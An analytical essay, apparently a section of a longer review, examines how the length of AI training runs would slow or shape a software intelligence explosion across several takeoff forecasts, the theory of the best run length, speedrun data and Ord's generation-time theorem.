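Davidson's two estimates, a 20% delay and a threefold slowdown, come from work specifically about retraining. Most forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, cover training time more briefly. Some researchers adjust a parameter to account for it or use it to argue about which kind of progress will come first. Others mention it in passing or leave it out of their calculations. Adding a delay would hardly change some of the forecasts' main figures but would more than double others.

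### An initial jump that outweighs the acceleration

Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress from the day a developer deploys ASARA, which they define as AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on r, which starts somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6 (median 1.2) and falls to zero as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Drawing these values at random many times, they find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress fits into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does.

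They say that their estimate of the initial jump already accounts for the time it takes to train new systems. In a variant of the model, they also replace N with N + 1, which adds the same extra doubling as in Davidson's retraining note.

| Outcome | Probability without the extra doubling | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 41% |
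| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 14% |

It is odd that a bottleneck makes the most extreme outcomes slightly more likely. The probable reason is how the variant treats progress that is slowing down. In the basic model, each software doubling takes 2^x times as long as the one before, where

x = p(1/r − 1)

and p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research. The variant replaces x with x/(1 + |x|). When progress is accelerating, x is negative and the change weakens the acceleration, as one would expect. When progress is slowing, x is positive and the change weakens the slowdown, because developers then have time for longer training runs. Near the ceiling r approaches zero and x grows without limit, but x/(1 + |x|) always stays below 1. A doubling in the variant therefore never takes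 more than twice as long as the previous one, even when software has almost no room left to improve. Every simulation slows down eventually, so even the fastest ones gain some extra progress this way.

The correction is tiny for the median parameters. N goes from 20 to 21, so each doubling is at first 3.2% shorter than the last, rather than 3.4%. The acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, where r drops below 1.

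The headline result depends much more on the initial jump than on the acceleration that follows. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computation, so with a fixed number of chips, making three years of AI progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it has recently. Their distribution for the initial jump gives a 60% chance of a value above six. They would have got about the same headline figure if progress had never accelerated after the jump, so an extra doubling that only affects the acceleration can't change it much.

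So it matters whether the initial jump allows for training time. The size of the jump is based on several estimates. In a survey of five researchers, direct answers about the overall pace implied a 10-fold jump in software progress, and separate answers about each source of speed-up implied 28-fold. Another estimate, based on how much researchers would slow down with less computation, gave 21-fold, and a simple growth formula gave 15-fold. The median finally chosen was lower, at 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easier improvements. Researchers who were asked about the overall pace may have considered training runs, but the growth formula has no term for them, and none of the estimates isolates their effect.

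If the estimate does not already allow for training time, doing so changes the result considerably. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so after an eightfold jump it doubles every 11 days, and a three-month training run spans eight doublings. If the AI researchers always run on software that is three months old, the paper's equations, with median parameters and no ceiling, give about 19 software doublings in the first year, short of the 24 needed for three years of AI progress. Reaching 24 would require an initial jump of about 11.5-fold, and the chance of a jump at least that large is about 37%.

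This rough calculation assumes that every improvement has to wait for retraining, which is too strict. The paper starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortens this to six months to include post-training. On those figures, about 30% of software progress comes from post-training and could reach the AI systems doing the research sooner.

The four-month results are harder to reconcile with current training runs. Fitting three years of progress into four months means 24 doublings, or one every five days on average, and a developer could finish only one three-month run in those four months. The retraining variant gives this outcome a 41% chance, but its formula doesn't include the length of the first run. It only requires that training time halve whenever the pace of progress doubles.

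### Training time as a limit on speed

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) discuss the delay more directly in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which compares three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI designing better chips, and AI building more chips. The main lag in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months to have their full effect, because manufacturers have to adapt their factories and then produce a large stock of the new chips. Davidson et al. estimate from the growth of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue that producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. New chip factories take years to build.

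Partly because of these lags, they expect the software loop to start first and to have the greatest potential for sudden change. Training time is also one reason they think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed that possibility in 2014.

They put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. This headline estimate is based on the returns to research and treats time lags as a separate constraint, so adding a training delay would not change it. A delay would, however, require larger gains from each generation in their faster scenarios. In one of these, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. If each generation had to wait for a three-month training run, nine months would allow three generations, and each would need 100 times the effective compute of the last to reach six orders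 of magnitude. They note that the lags might shorten during an explosion and that post-training takes much less time than training a new model.

Davidson and colleagues also consider it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, because developers could implement and test some post-training improvements in a day. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so daily doubling would make progress about 100 times faster. They expect post-training improvements to run into diminishing returns, after which the time needed to train new models would limit the pace of software progress. Daily doubling could not continue for long if training runs still took three months, because each run would have to deliver about 90 doublings at once, and they think software has room for only about 40 in total, or about 12 orders of magnitude.

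### Milestones closer together than training runs

The scenario *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and moves through increasingly capable AI researchers to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take human researchers with a fixed stock of chips. They then divide that time by the factor by which AI speeds up the work. This factor rises as the AI improves.

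| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The median time for the whole sequence is about a year, but the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The authors say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

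This calculation does not account for training time separately. If the estimates for human researchers include training time, the method divides it by the same speed-up as the rest of the work. Three months of training in the middle step would count as less than four days at a 25-fold speed-up, and as about nine hours at 250-fold. The median for the last step is two months, which is shorter than a current training run.

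In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a report which argues that the need to retrain is unlikely to decide whether a software intelligence explosion happens. They add that developers in their scenario generally don't train from scratch once they have the superhuman coder. These developers sometimes use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, and then continue training with a new approach. This is similar to the continuous retraining in Davidson's spreadsheets, which still made the explosion take at least three times as long when the first training run lasted 100 days.

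A simple way to add the delay is to assume that each of the three steps ends with a three-month training run that can't begin until the research is finished. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence would then rise from 13 months to about 22. Developers could shorten the delay by starting runs earlier, though the resulting models wouldn't use the latest discoveries.

The paper also answers the more general objection that any research task AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. It argues that AI could become much better at choosing experiments, so that each one teaches researchers more even if it takes as long as before. The same argument applies to training. If each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, progress per month can keep rising while training runs stay the same length. However, the next model doesn't arrive any sooner, and its arrival time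 is what matters for milestones two or three months apart.

In December 2025 the same researchers replaced this forecast with a more detailed model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It covers the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally self-improvement. It also lets the developer's stock of chips grow. With Lifland's parameters, superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. After considering factors outside the model, Lifland raises these probabilities to 30% and 60%.

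The post does not mention a training delay. Kokotajlo says in a footnote that he wants to think more about "serial speed bottlenecks" (steps that have to happen one after another), because the model currently assumes that computation for experiments will be the bottleneck. Training runs would count as serial steps, but the footnote doesn't mention them.

A delay would matter most in the fastest simulations. A takeoff of less than a year leaves time for at most three complete, consecutive three-month training runs, or more if developers shorten them. A delay would matter less in the median case, where improvements in research taste do not produce accelerating progress by themselves. If only taste were improving, each doubling of the AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In the 38% of simulations where successive doublings get faster, training time would become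 more important as progress continued.

### A friction that the equation leaves out

In their main argument, Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limited computation and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. Training runs appear to be the most important of these processes, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could limit the pace of progress even if each generation improves on the last by a growing margin. There is no direct evidence of how much training runs would limit progress, or how far post-training and better training efficiency could work around them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments hold back their progress.

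Their numerical estimate leaves this friction out. It uses the growth equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each software doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the authors start from today's pace, with no initial jump, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The pace is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

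4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, if returns stay at the same level and no other bottlenecks appear.

Training time would become a problem early in this sequence, because the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. Davidson's extra doubling would raise the estimate from 17 months to about 23. Including the growing difficulty of research, as in the corrected count of (1 + λ)N doublings, would raise it to about 38. Both figures assume that developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up.

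If training runs stayed at three months and every improvement had to wait for one, progress would take roughly four years to become ten times faster. It would slow by about a third in the first three months, because research would get harder while the AI researchers did not improve. Progress would take about a year to return to its starting pace. Four years is pessimistic, since some improvements need no new pretraining run, but it shows how much the 17-month estimate depends on AI researchers benefiting from each discovery immediately.

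*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, examines a related threshold, which Chan and colleagues describe as the point at which AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. They cite the paper for the view that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached this threshold but are probably getting close.

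Cunningham and Whitfill summarise the work in a short note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and computation for training or inference. They don't list the length of training runs, which is a different constraint from a shortage of training computation because a developer with enough chips for a run still has to wait for it to finish. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks they list overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. As in Davidson's models, a training delay would affect how rapid the acceleration is more than whether it happens.

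| Model | Treatment of retraining | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Part of the estimated initial jump; a variant changes N to N + 1 | About a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year |
| Davidson and colleagues | An explicit lag of about three months, separate from the headline probability | About a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates by itself |
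| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A footnote; no separate delay in the calculation | A median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project | No mention of a training delay in the post | A 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, with Lifland's parameters |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, as summarised for METR | Not among the bottlenecks in the summary | A long and rapid acceleration remains possible |
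| Chan and colleagues | One of four frictions in the text; no delay in the equation | A tenfold faster pace after about 17 months of full automation |

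## How long developers choose to train, and what has been measured

Most of these forecasts start from a training run of about three months, but developers choose how long to train. They can train for longer to get a better model, or wait for better methods and then train for less time. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out which choice gives the most computation for the money. The best length depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve, so their formula also indicates how run lengths might change once AI systems do the research.

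### When to start a run

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and needs a finished model by date T. It buys its chips at date S and trains until T. If it starts later, the same money buys better chips, but there is less time to use them. Let the computing power that the budget buys grow at a continuous rate g, so that H(S) = H₀ · e^(gS). The total computation by the deadline is then

F = H(S) · (T − S)

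and its derivative with respect to the starting date is

dF/dS = H(S) · [g(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is L = 1/g.

If 100 days remain before the deadline, waiting another day to start gives up 1% of the training time, so waiting is worthwhile if chips improve by more than 1% a day. As the deadline gets closer, each day becomes a larger share of the time left, and the developer should start training when that share equals the daily rate of chip improvement.

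Better algorithms and larger budgets are also reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling of hardware price-performance every 2.46 years, a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years, and a doubling of training computation every 6.3 months. The last figure reflects both better hardware and larger budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best run length |
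|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

They considered the rate of algorithmic progress their biggest uncertainty, because the 44-fold figure came from computer vision and predates much of the work on language models. In 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation, using a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in hardware. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, so g = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and L is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

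### Chips that arrive during the run

The 2025 update leaves out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started. This is right if only hardware and budgets are growing, since a growing budget then gives developers no reason to delay training. In that case L is 1/g, where g is the growth rate of hardware alone.

A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 shows that budgets matter again once algorithms improve too. The developer can add chips during the run, but it has to keep the training method it started with. Writing h, a and b for the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and budgets, the best length solves

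(1 + a/(h + b)) · hL + ab/(h + b)² · (e^((h + b)L) − 1) = 1

With the 2022 growth rates, the run length L is 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years when only hardware and algorithms improve. Runs are shorter because most of the chips arrive late. A developer that delays its start loses only the early part of the run, when it would have had few chips, and can use a better method for all the computation that follows.

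This also affects the 2025 figure. With Epoch AI's newer rates for algorithms and hardware and the 2022 rate for budgets, the equation gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

### The formula with a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms are the only reason to wait, so L is 1/a. If software doubles every D days, a is ln 2 ÷ D, so

L = D ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × D

Epoch AI's researchers did not apply the formula to an explosion, but doing so implies that the best run lasts about 44 days if software efficiency doubles every month and about 10 days if it doubles every week. In every case, training methods improve by a factor of e (about 2.7) during the best run.

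For a given deadline, a training run that lasts x times the best length delivers x · e^(1−x) times as much effective compute as a run of the best length.

| Software doubles every | Best run length | Effective compute from a three-month run, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 10.9 months | 57% |
| 3 months | 4.3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 44 days | 71% |
| 11 days | 16 days | 5% |
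| 1 week | 10 days | 0.3% |

A developer could therefore keep three-month runs for quite a while without losing much. Even with monthly doublings, it would get 71% of the effective compute it could have had. With a doubling every 11 days, the median starting pace in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, it would get only a twentieth and would have a very strong reason to shorten its runs.

These numbers are only as good as the assumptions behind the formula, and an explosion strains three of them.

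The first is the fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues defend it on the grounds that many labs start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. A developer whose AI researchers use each new model as soon as it is ready has no such deadline. It cares how good each model is throughout its use, including the weeks just before it is replaced. If the developer trains one model after another, each model's methods are L old when it enters service and 2L old when it leaves, or 1.5L on average. The run length that gives the best average (measured in doublings) is then 2/(3a), a third shorter than before. With monthly doublings, that is 29 days instead of 44. The formula also assigns no value to the time before a run starts, but a developer in an explosion could use its chips to run AI researchers until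 then. This is another reason to start late and train briefly.

The formula also assumes that the training method is fixed when a run starts. A developer that could switch to better methods partway through would have less reason to delay starting, and its runs could be longer.

The third problem is that growth isn't steady in an explosion. If the pace of software progress doubles each time software doubles N times, as in the models above, the best run lasts 1/N of the time left before software reaches infinity. With N at 5, each run would take a fifth of the remaining time and be 20% shorter than the last, which corresponds to a k of 0.8 in Eth and Davidson's series of ever shorter runs. But this calculation takes the path of software as given, while in an explosion the path depends on how soon each new model is used in the research. The formula also sets no minimum run length, although training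 steps take a minimum amount of time.

### How developers have behaved

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme run by Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the theory with 95 training runs. The longest, from 2019, lasted six months. This exceeded only the theory's shortest upper limit, which had been updated to 5.4 months to account for faster algorithmic progress.

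The evidence supports the limits better than the reasoning behind them. If developers delayed runs to get better chips, they would use recent ones, but the average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs also consistently yielded more computation per dollar, so developers could have gained by training for longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the researchers that progress is too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs this way. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the theory does not describe how developers chose run lengths, although its limits remain plausible.

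Some of these objections matter less in a software intelligence explosion. New generations of chips arrive a year or two apart, and a three-month run often falls between them, so waiting a few weeks gains nothing. If the stock of chips is fixed, this objection no longer applies, because developers would be waiting only for better algorithms. Algorithms also improve in jumps, but if AI researchers found improvements every day, waiting would be worthwhile more often.

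In a later comment on the post, a researcher at Epoch AI defended the limit of about a year but agreed that other considerations determine how long training runs actually last. Developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. That would explain why large runs at the time often took up to 90 days, well below the limit.

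Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). The estimate is based on 38 language models, each among the five largest by training computation when it was published. Longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If the trend continues and the 8.6-month limit on run length holds, runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

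At Epoch AI's rates, five years of progress make training methods about 240 times as efficient and training runs about five times as long. A developer that had used all those efficiency gains for speed could have trained a model as good as its old one in less than a two-hundredth of the time. Instead, developers used the gains and the extra months to train better models. The estimate shows that faster progress has not, by itself, made frontier runs shorter, but it covers only the largest models, so companies may also have done short runs for small ones.

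Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and in many cases far less. This figure limits the length of a training run only if the number of chips is known. At 40% of their peak speed, 30,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take about one month.

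The same article describes three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's chart of pretraining progress, dated August, September and November 2026. Gaps of one or two months between models could mean that training runs now take less than three months. The runs could equally have taken three months each and overlapped. In that case, new models would arrive more often, but training a model that uses a new discovery would still take as long.

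### Shorter training to a fixed result

The best record of people deliberately cutting training time comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss (its prediction error on unseen text) in the least time on eight H100 chips. Because the chips and the target stay the same, every improvement shortens training time.

METR (2026) reviewed the record history and found that 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold improvement, with the time halving roughly every four and a half months. By the later count in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 records had brought the improvement to 33-fold.

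Whether the time savings came from less computation or from better use of the chips matters for the retraining argument, because chip utilization has a limit. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the savings came from less computation, with other gains adding only a factor of about 1.1. Eth and Davidson rely on reducing computation to shorten training, and this works on a small scale.

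However, the halving time overstates how fast people were discovering new methods. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing ideas, and only 1.6 to ideas invented for the competition. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead spreads the gains over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model that the competition imitates, and estimates an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year with the data unchanged. At that rate, the fixed-chip formula would give a best run length of about two years.

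The competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to carry over to frontier models, which can have a thousand times as many weights. Others already have. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights that was invented for the speedrun.

AI systems have begun to contribute, but their gains on methods that people have already refined have been modest so far. In July 2026, METR (2026) had six AI models try to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and compared their spending with the cost of human work. Two prolific contributors said that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, which METR prices at roughly $2,500. The best AI agents were more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000 of spending, when they had made training about 1% faster. When METR re-tested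 the solutions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no real progress.

METR was surprised that each record had taken about the same human effort. In the growth equation, constant effort per percentage gain implies a β near zero and a very high r. Two interviews and an AI model's guesses about working hours are weak evidence for such a surprising result.

On another track of the competition, contestants reduce the number of training steps, which have to happen one after another. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks reducing the count to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. That 2% saving took about 10,000 trial runs. A developer could not do 10,000 trials of a three-month run, so it would have to test ideas on small models and hope they still worked at full size. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Anthropic's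 Fable 5 cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in nearly nine days, though the human record was by then 2,600.

One of the few published results from frontier training is much smaller. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which would save less than a day on a 90-day run. This is still more direct evidence than the speedrun because it comes from training a leading model.

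Anthropic's own tests gave far larger numbers. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

If AI could speed up a frontier run this much, three months would become less than two days. But a speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, and the contrast with METR's 1% suggests that the code in Anthropic's test left far more room for improvement. Frontier developers have already spent years improving the code they use for real training runs. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is good evidence that AI models have become much better at this kind of work, but weak evidence of how much time they could take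 off a real pretraining run. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also performed well on a version of the speedrun in METR's evaluation, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### The pace of pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how quickly its base models had been improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, as a shared measure of progress, where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

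Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls as much during a three-month training run as it used to in 21 months. If the trend is real, developers forgo much more improvement while waiting for a run to finish than they did before.

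The dataset covers only 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a small sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz of Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this.

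Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show how long the runs were. Loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI used more chips, trained for longer, found better algorithms or prepared better data. Only the last two are software improvements that could shorten a run. We would need to know how much computation went into each model to calculate g from the curve, and then the best run length from g. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would shorten the best run length, but developers might again prefer better models to faster runs.

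Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning.

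METR assessed overall progress at Anthropic, including post-training. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's findings: capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Shorter training runs could produce that result, but so could larger gains from each run or more frequent post-training. Outsiders can't easily check which it was, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

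Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of one Gemini 4 model to more computation and organisational investment. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI systems helping to build their successors are a major reason for the lab's recent progress. The October account deserves more weight because it comes with measurements, though the lab may also have changed in between. Neither account gives the length of a training run, and AI can write most of a lab's code without making its training runs shorter.

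## Generation time and whether growth can run away

The length of training runs affects the shape of an intelligence explosion as well as its pace. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that AI capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Generation time is the calendar time between when a developer starts using an AI system and when it starts using the better system that the first one helped produce. It includes research, testing and deployment as well as the training run.

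### Faster than exponential, and infinite

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Growth is called super-exponential if its rate keeps rising without limit, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord divides super-exponential growth into singular growth, which reaches infinity at a particular date, and sub-singular growth, which also keeps accelerating but is finite at every date. Recent models of AI progress tend to treat the two alike.

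Sub-singular growth can be extremely fast. If software doubled once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on, it would double 1,023 times in ten years, but it would never become infinite.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable. If a model has a singularity at some date, something the model leaves out must limit real growth before then.

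Under full automation, the usual growth equation has the form

dA/dt = kA^q

where A is the level of software and q is 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls the exponent r, which here stands for the returns to research.) When q is 1, growth is exponential. When q is above 1, which happens exactly when the returns to research are above 1, software goes through infinitely many doublings in a finite time, as in the accelerating version of the papers example. No value of q gives sub-singular acceleration. Anyone who uses this equation and finds that progress keeps accelerating will therefore also find a date on which software becomes infinite.

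The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how easily this happens. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n. With A starting at 1 and k set to 1, the solution is

A = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. This n is the same quantity as N, the number of software doublings needed before the pace doubles. If software starts out doubling once a month and N is 5, the formula gives infinity after 7.2 months. A larger n pushes the date back but never removes it.

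Under other equations, growth can accelerate without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, and the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Moravec tried a similar equation and found the same kind of growth, but he got a singularity when he squared the logarithm.

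Ord gives a general test. If dA/dt = f(A) and f is always positive, the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. The equation with A log A could describe a workforce in which each researcher contributes slightly more as the number of colleagues rises, because they build on one another's work. But only a narrow range of equations gives sub-singular acceleration, and Ord thinks it would hardly matter if improvements fed back into research instantly.

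### Generations of fixed length

When AI researchers have to wait for a new model, their capability rises in steps. Let Aₙ be the level after n generations. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If each generation takes three months, 20 of them finish in five years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite after five years, however steeply f rises. The same argument works for any date, and for generations that vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum. Growth can still be super-exponential. Ord concludes that once we account for the length of the loop, super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the default.

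The growth equation can be adapted to show this. Suppose N is 5 and software starts out doubling once a month, but the AI researchers run on the same model for 100 days at a time, then switch to a new one that uses everything they have found.

| Generation | Day it ends | Software level | Gain in this generation | Doubling time in this generation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 3.7-fold | 53 |
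| 2 | 200 | 17 | 4.6-fold | 45 |
| 3 | 300 | 105 | 6.1-fold | 38 |
| 4 | 400 | 919 | 8.8-fold | 32 |
| 5 | 500 | 12,800 | 14-fold | 26 |
| 6 | 600 | 324,000 | 25-fold | 21 |

The equation reaches infinity on day 216 if there is no wait for retraining. With the wait, the AI researchers are only 17 times as productive on that day as at the start. The gains keep growing, and in the long run each generation multiplies the total number of doublings by about r, which is 1.25 here. Returns above 1 therefore still accelerate progress but no longer produce a singularity. After nine generations, or about two and a half years, software has improved by 12 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the most that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think possible.

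### The theorem

Developers may be able to shorten the loop, so Ord also allows each generation to have its own length. Capability then reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the generations add up to a finite total;
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations accumulate.

Capability passes every finite level by some finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no upper bound across generations. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If capability has an upper bound, extra generations can't take it past that bound. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, so capability passes every level before then. Ord calls the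 condition on generation times the Zeno condition because it determines whether infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail this condition, as the training runs of 2/n months did in the earlier example. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years, the first lasts six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and all the generations together take one year.

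| Generations completed | Years taken if the nth lasts 1/n years | Years taken if the nth lasts 1/2^n years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 1 |

The boundary lies very close to 1/n, since even 1/n^1.01 gives a finite total. If the total is infinite, larger gains per generation can't produce a singularity. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth generation takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity, despite its much smaller gains.

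Numerical versions of these cases also show how little we can infer from the theorem about the near future. If both processes start at A = 1 and time is measured in months, the one without a singularity passes 10^600 in just over two months, when the other has only tripled. The slower process reaches infinity, but only after more than eight years. Ord recognises that classifying growth by what happens at infinity may not apply neatly to a world with limits.

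### Why doubling time is the wrong measure

Researchers often describe the pace of AI progress by its doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that generation. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. In the example with 100-day generations, the doubling time falls from 53 days to 21 and continues towards zero, although the generations never get shorter. A doubling time that shrinks to zero indicates super-exponential growth, but we need the generation times to tell whether growth can be singular.

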